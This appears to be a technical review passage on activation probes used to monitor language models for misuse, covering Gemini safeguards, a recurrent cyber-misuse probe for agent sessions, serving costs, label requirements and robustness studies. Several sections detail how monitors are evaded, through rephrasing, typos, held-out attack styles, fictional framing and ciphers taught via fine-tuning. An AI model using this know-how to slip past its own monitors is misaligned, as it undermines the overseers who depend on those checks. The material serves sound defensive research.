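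Google has since described probes as part of its biology safeguards too. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) published an account of how it assesses and limits biological risks from its models, from threat modeling to monitoring. AI News reported that the company's safeguards include classifiers and probes that flag risky activity in real time, and that it also analyzes logs for subtler misuse these filters might miss.

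The newest public model, Gemini 4 Argon, has three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarizes them from a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The first layer analyzes the request and its context. The second uses "specific internal components" to detect inputs that only seem harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous. The components in the second layer could well be probes, but the summary does not call them that.

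Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse separately from how well they resist jailbreaks. Both tests are necessary because the selected probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 91% of plain attack requests but only 58% of the same kind of request inside a story.

Google also relies on knowing who the user is. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon went first to a group of trusted cyber defenders through Google's Fairwind Program. Like Anthropic's exemptions for verified users, this vetting gives Google information about the user that a prompt may not contain.

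## Monitoring the Beam model in live use, and what a probe costs

Google's cascade leaves doubtful prompts to a second model, but Reflection AI, which makes the language model Beam, wanted a probe accurate enough to use by itself. The probe also had to follow an AI agent through a whole session, from the user's first request to the agent's last command. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting probe, which detects requests for cyber-attacks and help with them. They tested it on recorded sessions, then measured how much it slows Beam down with up to 64 simulated users at once.

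### A probe with a memory

The Iris Cyber Probe reads the activation that Beam has computed after 26 layers. A small network reduces the activation's 5,120 numbers to 64 at each token. These go into a minGRU, a simple recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the session in 128 numbers, called its state. Each token updates the state:

new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × candidate

The minGRU uses the current token's 64 numbers to compute the candidate values and the gates g, which lie between 0 and 1. A final linear step turns the state into a harm score. The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters.

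The update resembles the moving average in Anthropic's 2025 study, which always gave the newest token a weight of one half. With that weight, an earlier clue shrinks to 0.1% of its size after ten tokens. The minGRU learns when to use a large or small weight. If the weight g were 0.001 on ordinary code, 37% of the clue would remain after 1,000 tokens.

Memory helps in agent sessions because the same command can be routine or destructive depending on what came before. In one test session, a user described destroying a company's billing records as routine cleanup and later told the agent to overwrite a ledger so that nobody could recover it. The probe flagged the request and the agent's response, but a text monitor based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, flagged neither.

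The study does not show whether an early-layer probe would have been good enough. Alfano and colleagues tried only three depths, after 23, 26 and 30 layers, and they don't give Beam's total number of layers.

### Labels for passages

The training set had 52,387 conversations with about a million labeled passages. Slightly over half of the conversations came from deployment data, about a third from an automated red-teamer, and the rest from outside suppliers. The red-teamer could return to an earlier point in a session and try something else, or replace the result of one of the agent's tools.

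A language model split each conversation into passages, each with one request, action or explanation. It labeled each passage by working through a fixed set of questions about Reflection AI's policy. It left a passage unlabeled if an answer was uncertain and the possible answers led to different verdicts.

With labels like these, a probe can learn that a request was harmful and the refusal that followed was not. The researchers measured the benefit by training pairs of probes that differed only in whether each passage or each whole session had a label. They scored the probes by partial AUROC over false-positive rates up to 10%, scaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. At finding harmful requests, the probes trained on passage labels scored 0.89 to 0.90, and those trained on session labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. Session labels worked slightly better for deciding whether a session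 contained any harm.

### Catching passages and catching sessions

The comparison with text monitors used 6,282 new sessions containing about 25,000 harmful passages and 92,000 benign ones. Kimi K3 and two smaller models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored each passage after reading a policy and the preceding conversation. The researchers set thresholds on separate validation sessions so that each monitor would raise an alarm in at most 5% or 1% of the benign sessions.

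| Threshold | Result on the test sessions | Iris probe | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 60.6% |
| 5% | Benign passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 5% | Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| 1% | Harmful passages caught | 65.0% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| 1% | Benign passages flagged | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1% | Harmful sessions caught | 80.2% | 64.9% | 73.3% |

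The study's main result is that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, but the probe also flagged more benign passages at that threshold. The probe was still clearly better at equal false-positive rates. Averaged over false-positive rates up to 10%, it caught 78% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 58% (partial AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.781).

The difference nearly disappears for whole sessions at the 5% threshold, because a monitor has to catch only one of a session's harmful passages. An operator who ends a session at the first alarm would gain little from the probe at that threshold, but more at the stricter one. The probe is most useful to an operator who wants to stop individual steps and let the rest of the session continue.

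The probe flagged 10.8% of benign passages, but about 96% of those false alarms came in sessions that also contained harmful passages. In entirely benign sessions, it flagged 0.8% of passages. When the researchers read some of the false alarms from harmful sessions, many seemed to contain harm that the labeling model had missed.

The same labeling process produced the training and test labels, which favors the probe because it was trained on a million labels from that process, while the text monitors had only written instructions. A text classifier like those Anthropic uses, fine-tuned on the same passages, would have been a harder test for the probe.

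The probe was also late to raise an alarm in many sessions. Its first alarm came during the first harmful passage in 56% of harmful sessions, before it in 10%, and after it in 28%. It raised no alarm in the remaining 6%.

### Single requests, ordinary coding and recorded attacks

Text monitors did better than the probe on isolated prompts when false alarms had to be rare. Alfano and colleagues tested both on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions from CyberSecEval, Meta's cybersecurity benchmark. At the stricter threshold, the probe caught 68% of the harmful requests, compared with 53% to 62% for the text monitors, but it flagged 15 of the harmless questions, while each text monitor flagged only one or two. Averaged over false-positive rates up to 10%, the probe caught about 75% of the harmful requests and the text monitors caught 77% to 80%. A prompt-stage monitor for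 a chatbot handles requests like these, so the probe's lead in long agent sessions may not carry over there.

The text monitors also raised fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary programming. Among 3,217 benign sessions between real users and coding agents, the probe flagged 18 (0.56%) at the looser threshold, and no text monitor flagged more than three. The comparison isn't quite fair to the probe, which scored every token in sessions of up to a million tokens, while the text monitors usually gave one verdict per session.

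Even a false-alarm rate of 0.56% would be too high for automatic blocking if harmful sessions are rare. If 100 sessions in a million were harmful and the probe caught 94% of them, only about one alarm in 60 would be real. An operator would probably still want a second check before ending anyone's session, even though the aim is to do without one.

The probe caught most recorded jailbreaks. Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, had tried 15,507 attacks on Beam, and 1,282 had succeeded. When the researchers replayed the successful ones, the probe flagged 1,171 before Beam's answer began and another 24 during the answer. The share of attacks that got through fell from 8.27% to 0.72% with only the alarms raised before the answer, and to 0.56% with all of them. Monitoring during the answer therefore added little in this test. The remaining successes still covered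 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behavior that Shade had targeted, and Shade could not adapt its attacks to the probe's alarms.

### Operations per token

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number in an activation vector, or about 2d operations per token for a vector of length d. A model's layers normally produce vectors of the same length, so a linear probe takes the same amount of compute at layer 6 as at layer 54.

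A language model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Beam's full name, Beam-501B-A23B, indicates that it has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token, so it does about 46 billion operations per token. The table also includes an all-layer linear probe of the kind Anthropic developed for Constitutional Classifiers++. Wu and Wei (2026) trained such probes on open models in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, and their probe for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 100,352 weights. The percentages and the operation counts for the two linear probes are calculated here from these sizes.

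| Probe | Model | Operations per token | Share of the model's own operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | Beam | 10,240 | 0.00002% |
| Iris probe | Beam | 688,384 | 0.0015% |
| Linear, all layers | Qwen2.5 7B | 200,704 | 0.0014% |

About 95% of the Iris probe's operations go into reducing 5,120 numbers to 64, so its memory adds little computation. For an average test session of about 41,000 tokens, the probe needs 28 billion operations, fewer than Beam needs for one token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so even if it processed each token only once, it would do about 300,000 times as many operations as the probe.

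Alfano and colleagues also tried a probe that compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the session's length. It caught harmful passages about as well as the Iris probe but would need about 30 times as many operations for a session of average length.

### Measured delay

Operation counts leave out the time a server spends copying activations, scheduling work and waiting for scores. To measure the full effect, Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs) with SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. They held back each output token until its score arrived. The table gives the results for 64 simultaneous users.

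| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU with Beam | Probe on a fifth GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (no probe = 100) | 100 | 95.2 | 99.4 |
| Output per GPU (no probe = 100) | 100 | 95.2 | 79.5 |
| Median time to finish a request | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The study's summary reports the 0.6% loss of output with a fifth GPU, which understates the probe's overhead. That setup uses 25% more hardware, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. Having the probe share a GPU with Beam uses the hardware more efficiently, unless one extra GPU could score the activations from several copies of Beam. But sharing raises the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

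The 4.8% loss on a shared GPU is about 3,000 times the loss expected from the operation count, although a small part of it comes from how the benchmark measured time. Most of the loss must therefore come from handling the data, and a probe on an earlier layer would have just as much data to handle. An earlier probe could still shorten the wait somewhat, because it could compute its score while the model runs the remaining layers.

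### Software for running probes

Few companies can write this kind of serving software from scratch. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that attaches probes to models running in two common programs, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. Reflection AI provides instructions for using its probe with SGLang and vLLM. Goodfire, which built Rakuten's probes, described production cyber monitors for Kimi K3 in October 2026. According to Alfano and colleagues, Goodfire has not openly released the software that connects these monitors to the serving engine.

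Undercurrent can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe makes the model wait and can stop the request. An asynchronous probe takes activations from a queue while the model continues, so it adds no delay as long as it keeps up. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, the operator had to choose between missing about half of the activations and cutting the model's output by about half.

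The delay from inline probes is roughly

added time per token = number of readings × (time to copy an activation + time to run the probe)

Khatri measured the delay from probes using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop CPU. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, which otherwise took about 47. The overall effect on speed was too small to distinguish from random variation. The same delay would matter more on a GPU, where the model would take much less time per token. If each token took 10 milliseconds, for example, the probes would add 13%. Khatri hasn't yet measured this delay on a GPU, so the Beam study is the better guide for large models.

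### What stopping early would save

Since the probe itself costs the same at any depth, a shallow probe saves computation only if the server can skip the later layers. Suppose a model has L layers, the probe reads layer k, and the server drops a request as soon as the probe flags it. If b is the share of requests dropped, and they are of average length, the share of prompt processing saved is

saving = b × (1 − k/L)

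Blocking a request with a probe at layer 6 of a 60-layer model saves 90% of that request's prompt processing. Anthropic's production system marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal. At that rate, the probe would save 0.05% × 90% = 0.045% of prompt processing overall. The table extends this illustrative calculation to other depths and kinds of traffic.

| Share of texts dropped after the probe | Probe at layer 6 | Probe at layer 20 | Probe at layer 40 |
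|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.045% | 0.033% | 0.017% |
| 10% | 9% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 45% | 33% | 17% |
| 100% (the model runs only for the probe) | 90% | 67% | 33% |

Blocking a request also saves the computation needed to generate the answer, but a probe on the last layer saves just as much of this computation if it decides before the answer begins.

A small loss of accuracy would cancel the 0.045% saved by stopping early. In a cascade, each additional false alarm triggers a run of the second classifier. If that classifier uses a tenth as much computation as the main model, sending it an extra 0.45% of traffic uses as much computation as the early stop saves. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so a shallow probe that escalated 6% would add more computation than it saved. The server also can't drop escalated requests at layer 6, because most of them are harmless and need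 an answer.

Current serving software may not be able to stop between layers. Khatri explains that vLLM processes many requests together and checks for canceled ones only between steps. In a demonstration using Hugging Face, a probe at layer 6 of GPT-2 flagged an insult while the model was still processing the prompt, but the model finished the prompt and generated one token before it stopped.

For very long prompts, stopping partway through the text would save more than stopping at an early layer. The Beam benchmark let the server process up to 16,384 prompt tokens per step, so a prompt of 163,840 tokens would take at least ten steps. If the harmful passage is in the first part, the server could stop after one or two steps and save 80% to 90% of the work, whichever layer the probe reads. This saving also applies only to blocked requests.

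### When a shallow probe would pay

A shallow probe would be worthwhile if most of the traffic consisted of banned requests, for example during an automated attack on a public service. If the server blocked half of all requests at layer 6 of 60, it would save 45% of prompt processing. An operator could also block the attacker's accounts, which would save all the processing of their requests.

The last row of the table is the more promising case. A company might search its stored conversations for a newly discovered pathogen, or remove documents about weapons from a training set. These texts don't need an answer, so the layers above the probe don't need to run. The same applies to a second model that runs only to supply activations, like Rakuten's. A company could delete the unused layers and serve the shortened model as a text classifier.

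A shortened model could also work as a gate that blocks some prompts before they reach the main model. If the gate consists of the first 6 of the main model's 60 layers but runs separately, it adds 10% to the compute needed to process every prompt, so it must block more than 10% of prompts to reduce the total. If the main model could continue from the gate's activations at layer 6, blocking any prompt would save compute. With the same 10%, though, a company could run a small classifier built for the task, and in Anthropic's 2025 study a separate classifier of about that size was more accurate than the best linear probe.

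There is some evidence that a shallow gate could be accurate enough for easy tasks. Khatri trained linear probes to recognize toxic comments from the last prompt token's activation at five of GPT-2's 12 layers. The AUROC was 0.82 after the first layer and 0.85 after both the fourth and the last. The test had only 300 comments, too few to detect small differences between layers.

### How many examples a new subject needs

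The main work in covering a new subject is usually collecting labeled examples. Estimates of how many a probe needs range from a few dozen to more than a million, partly because the studies use probes for different tasks.

McKenzie and colleagues could adapt their probes for high-stakes conversations to new data with only 32 labeled examples because they had already trained the probes on synthetic conversations. A company that already has a probe for dangerous biology might extend it to another pathogen in the same way, but it would have to train a probe for an unrelated subject from scratch.

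A company starting from nothing may have only a few examples of what it wants to catch and plenty of ordinary traffic. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or hundreds to thousands. For the five best probes, using all the available negative examples raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives barely changed the AUROC.

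Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write variations on the real spam. Doubling the positive examples with these improved the probes roughly as much as doubling them with real spam. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 with artificial examples made the probes worse, possibly because the probes began to detect the language model's style.

The word "reliable" in the title is too strong. At a false-positive rate of 1%, probes trained with extra negative examples caught slightly less of the spam in text messages, a type of data they had not been trained on. Spam is also easy for a language model to recognize, and the study kept only examples that the model could already classify correctly. Detecting such spam may be fairly close to detecting a well-known subject, but it is much easier than telling a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it.

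Wu and Wei built their data sets to make that distinction hard. Each example has a near-twin with the opposite label. One harmful request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes", for example, and its harmless twin asks about "stage money". They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels and fitted a formula to the probe's error, E, defined as 1 minus the AUROC:

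E = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N)

Here D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and B is a constant that depends on the model family and the task. F is the lowest error a probe on that model can reach, which falls as the model gets larger. With no labels, the formula gives 0.5, the same as guessing. For an all-layer probe that classifies statements as true or false, on the Qwen2.5 family, B is 3,400 and F is 0.15 × N^(−0.22). The table gives the AUROCs calculated from these values.

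| Labels | 0.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The formula is rough, typically off from the measured errors by 0.03, but the effect of model size is large. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the largest needed 240. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. Developers of the largest models may therefore need fewer labels than studies of small models suggest.

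Thirty-two labels are almost useless on these tasks, but Wu and Wei found that they were enough to bring probes close to their best possible score on some public safety data sets. In many public sets, the words alone reveal the label. The data for a new subject detector would probably be similar, since texts about a pathogen use different words from most other texts, so the detector might need only dozens or hundreds of examples. The data for a harm detector for the same pathogen would be more like the sets with near-twins, and the detector could need tens of thousands of examples.

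A linear probe on the last token of one layer needed fewer labels than the all-layer probe to approach its best score, but the all-layer probe overtook it when there were many labels. The simpler probe may therefore be the better choice when few labels are available.

The Beam study is at the resource-intensive end of the range, and its probe was still improving at a million labeled passages. With 10,000 passages, the minGRU was no better than a probe without memory, so the more complex design helped only with much more data.

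The source of the training data also made a large difference. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of the probe on about 325,000 passages from their automated red-teamer alone, and another on a similar number from all their sources. On sessions from deployment and outside suppliers, the first version had a partial AUROC of 0.70 and the second 0.84. On the red-teamer's own sessions, the second version scored only 0.007 lower than the first. A company that can generate unlimited artificial attacks would still benefit from labeling some real traffic.

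### A new probe for each model

A company that replaces its main model also has to train a new probe, but it can reuse the labels on its old conversations unless the policy changes, which makes later probes much cheaper than the first. The company runs those conversations through the new model and trains the probe on the resulting activations. For a training set as large as Beam's, that means processing 2.1 billion tokens. The company also has to set new thresholds on benign traffic.

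Old conversations are slightly less useful for training a probe if a different model wrote the answers. Alfano and colleagues compared probes trained on sessions generated by Beam and by DeepSeek V4.1, using Beam's activations in both cases. On new Beam sessions, the probe trained on Beam's own sessions had a partial AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the probe trained on DeepSeek's.

Wu and Wei's formula can help a company estimate how many labels to collect before it trains a probe on a larger model. Fitted to the smaller models in a family, it predicted the probe's error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A prediction error of 0.02 matters little when the AUROC is around 0.8, but when the AUROC is 0.98 it is as large as the probe's remaining error.

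## Whether probes still work when the wording changes

More labels help only if the probe learns from them to recognize a subject or a harm, rather than quirks in how the training prompts were written. Testing the probe on more prompts of the same kind can't show which it has learned. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful requests mostly learn the quirks.

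### High accuracy on familiar data

They trained probes on the last token's activation in the final layer of seven open models. Each training set combined one collection of harmless prompts with one of harmful prompts. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

The researchers then tried prompts from other collections. They trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, together with either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two sets of harmful prompts. These probes wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in the Dolly set and missed most of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two other harmful sets. The table gives the share they caught.

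| Model | HarmBench, after BeaverTailsEval | HarmBench, after ForbiddenQuestions | AdvBench, after BeaverTailsEval | AdvBench, after ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5% | 7.5% | 34.2% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5% | 0.0% | 21.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 7.5% | 41.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5% | 0.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |
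| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5% | 2.0% | 43.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0% | 2.5% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Larger models did not reliably help. The probe on Llama 3.1 70B caught fewer harmful requests than the one on the 8B version in all four tests.

In six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. This is probably because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe could fit that training data well by flagging questions, and would then miss harmful instructions.

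Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. A probe's high score on familiar data is therefore no evidence that it detects more than words and short phrases, though this doesn't prove that the probes use the same cues as the classifier.

### Harmless requests with a harmful form

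To test what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful requests, with Alpaca or Dolly as the harmless examples, still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites.

GPT-4o then reworded the harmless rewrites so that they no longer had the form of the originals, and most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the share of harmless prompts flagged by probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless examples.

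| Model | Source of the prompts | Same form as the harmful request | Different form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 76% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 76% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 64% | 0% |

The probes had therefore learned to react to the phrasing of an instruction. They also reacted to trigger words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary.

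The training data made both mistakes easy. It contained few harmless prompts that shared the phrasing or vocabulary of the harmful ones, so nothing penalized a probe for using those cues. The researchers also reworded only harmless prompts, so the rewording test shows that a change of form removes false alarms but doesn't measure how many harmful requests a probe would miss after the same change.

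A detector for anthrax should respond to the word "anthrax", even in a harmless question. But it shouldn't flag a request for a bread recipe just because it is phrased like the anthrax questions in the training set. A company can guard against this by adding plenty of off-subject prompts with the same phrasing to the training set.

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of those in Alpaca and Dolly. So the models could distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, but the probes had not learned to detect that distinction in the activations.

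### Holding out whole data sets

A probe trained on only two collections is easy to fault, since anyone building a real monitor would use more. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, ordinary chat and instructions planted in emails or tool results. Fomin merged two of the collections, leaving 17, then repeatedly trained a linear probe on 16 and tested it on the one left out. The table compares the AUROC from this method with that from the usual one, which mixes all the collections before splitting them into training and test prompts.

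| Model | All collections mixed | Whole collection held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Part of the drop may come from the way Fomin pooled the scores of 17 different probes. If some probes give generally higher scores than others, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well.

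The rest probably comes from probes recognizing which collection a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 collections are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognizes the collection can infer the label. A classifier trained to identify the collection from Llama's activations was right 89% of the time. Even on five collections that mix harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower when the probe had not trained on the collection being tested.

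Results for a single collection could be far from the average. On InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the results of an agent's tools, the probe caught 99% of the attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

Fomin looked for the cues responsible by training probes on features from a sparse autoencoder and checking how much each feature's weight depended on a single collection:

retention = the smallest value of (weight with one collection left out) / (weight with all collections)

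If a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe is trained on all collections and 0.1 when the emails are left out, its retention is 0.05 or less, and it probably responds to email formatting. Fomin counted every feature with retention below 0.5 as a shortcut, and found that shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama and 44% in Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and other cutoffs give shares from 14% to 56% for Llama.

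Removing the shortcuts from Llama's probe hardly changed its AUROC, because other features contained the same information. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small collections more weight or training the probe against a second classifier that predicts the source. The best one raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Another, deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the source, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. About 9% of the probe's weight lay in those directions, compared with 0.4% for 16 random ones, so deleting them also removed some of the information the probe used to detect harm.

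### Spreading the evidence over more text

He et al. attribute some of the reliance on trigger words to the way probes pool their scores. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a training method that gives the most weight to the most suspicious part of an exchange, so a probe can do well in training by learning a short list of alarming terms. Adding harmless scientific conversations to the training data did not solve this problem.

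Besides averaging the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, they penalize isolated spikes in harmless conversations during training:

penalty = Σ p_t × (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

Here z̄_t is the probe's average total over the window ending at token t, μ is the weighted mean of these averages, and p_t is a weight that rises with z̄_t. The penalty is large when a few windows score much higher than the others. The researchers do not apply it to harmful conversations, where the genuine evidence may be in one or two places.

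On biology conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the older method had a log-space AUROC of 0.65. Averaging eight windows raised it to 0.79, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.82. On chemical weapons, it rose only from 0.79 to 0.82. In one example, a novelist asked for names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola". Only the older probe flagged the request.

The windows overlap, so the same alarming word can appear in all eight. This weakens the requirement for several pieces of evidence, and the benefit may come partly from spreading the training signal over more tokens. On the innocent prompts full of biology terms, the new probe's AUROC was only 0.015 to 0.027 higher than the older one's. Long technical conversations between experts remain difficult because alarming terms appear throughout and produce steady high scores instead of spikes.

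### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Models can recognize harmful requests when asked, so another remedy is to ask the model whether a request is harmful before reading its activations. Tillman and Mossing did this with GPT-4o, and Anthropic did it with its suffix probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) varied the suffix, the text added after the user's prompt, to test which part of the question matters. The server can process the suffix on a copy of its stored intermediate results and then discard the copy, so the suffix doesn't affect the answer.

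One suffix was an instruction to begin by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another was an instruction to classify it as "A" or "B", with no explanation of what the letters meant. Others contained an instruction to read carefully or an unrelated fact about the ocean. As in Fomin's study, every test used a collection that was not in the probe's training data.

The malicious-or-benign suffix raised the average AUROC by 0.038 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.032 with Gemma 4 12B and 0.006 with Qwen3.5 9B. The meaningless letters gave similar gains of 0.036, 0.027 and 0.012. The unrelated fact had no effect with Llama. An instruction to classify therefore seems to matter more for the overall ranking than a description of what to look for.

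At a strict threshold, however, naming the classes made a large difference for Llama and a smaller one for Gemma. The table gives the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over nine collections.

| Model | No suffix | "A" or "B" | Malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |

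In Gemma, the suffix seems to work by making different kinds of attack look alike. Without a suffix, the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts was almost unrelated from one collection to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 (1 would mean identical directions). A classification suffix raised the similarity to 0.90. Llama's and Qwen's directions already transferred well between collections, so there was less to gain from adding a suffix.

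Even with the best suffix, the probes missed about half or more of the harmful prompts at that threshold. A badly chosen suffix can also make detection worse. Telling Llama to read carefully lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63 on a set of attempts to extract a password. David and Fomin probed only late layers and tested only chat prompts. An early-layer probe would probably gain less from a suffix, because the model has had few layers in which to relate the instruction to the prompt.

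### Typing errors

A typo can change a probe's score a good deal even when the request stays the same. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with neighboring ones on the keyboard and measured how far the activations turned. At the mistyped token, the angle between the old and new activations averaged 43° to 56° in three models. By comparison, activations for two unrelated prompts typically differed by about 35° at the end of the prompt. After about ten more tokens, the change caused by the typo was less than 15% of its original size.

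A probe that reads only the last token is most vulnerable to errors near the end of the prompt. David and colleagues made an average of 3.3 small changes to each prompt, such as a typo in the last word or a period in place of a question mark. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts caught by a last-token probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the problem.

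They also tested probes that pool over several tokens, and a harsher change that put a typo in every second word. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of harmful prompts caught.

| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, averaged over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
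| Attention or maximum over all tokens | 0.5 or less | about 3.8 |

Pooling nearly eliminates the loss from a few errors, but no pooling method fully protects against typos throughout the text. For the last-token probe, training on prompts with typos reduced the loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. Adding a fixed suffix and reading the probe there reduced it to 0.6, because the suffix puts correctly typed words between the errors and the probe.

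Unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than typos. When the researchers held out whole collections, the AUROC on text without added typos fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe.

### Evidence that probes are robust

Other studies are more favorable. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, reported that probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and harder to evade. The probes and classifiers also made unrelated mistakes, much as Anthropic later found with Claude. Determined attackers and specially trained models can still lower a probe's scores.

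Text classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar data too. Fomin compared the Llama probe, tested on held-out collections, with Meta's Llama Guard at false-positive rates of 3% to 4%. The probe caught more jailbreaks (60% against 29%) and more planted instructions (53% against 27%). Llama Guard was much better at catching plain harmful requests, the task Meta trained it for (97% against the probe's 65%). Deepset's text classifier caught nearly every attack but flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

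Some of the most impressive results for probes involve ciphers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) studied services that let customers train a model further on their own data. A customer could use such a service to teach the model a cipher and then ask harmful questions in it. Youstra and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on several ciphers and on ordinary tasks, then trained a single linear probe on activations from many of these versions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each monitor caught in three ciphers that were not in the probe's training data.

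| Monitor | New key for a familiar letter cipher | Message hidden in verse | New type of cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer 32 of 80 | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| The retrained Llama model, asked about the input | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| A Claude Sonnet model, asked about the text | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The probe was clearly better only on the verse, which looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know the trick. The test also has a serious gap, because every enciphered request in it was harmful. A probe that flagged all enciphered text would have scored just as well. The same goes for the two prompted models, which were told to look for encoded messages.

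In a more informative test, He and colleagues trained probes only on ordinary text, then applied five character-level ciphers to users' messages. When Llama 3.1 8B didn't know the cipher, the probes' AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67, close to guessing. After the researchers taught the model the cipher, the same probes scored 0.96 to 0.99 without retraining. This is good evidence that a probe can detect meaning not visible in the characters, provided the model has decoded it.

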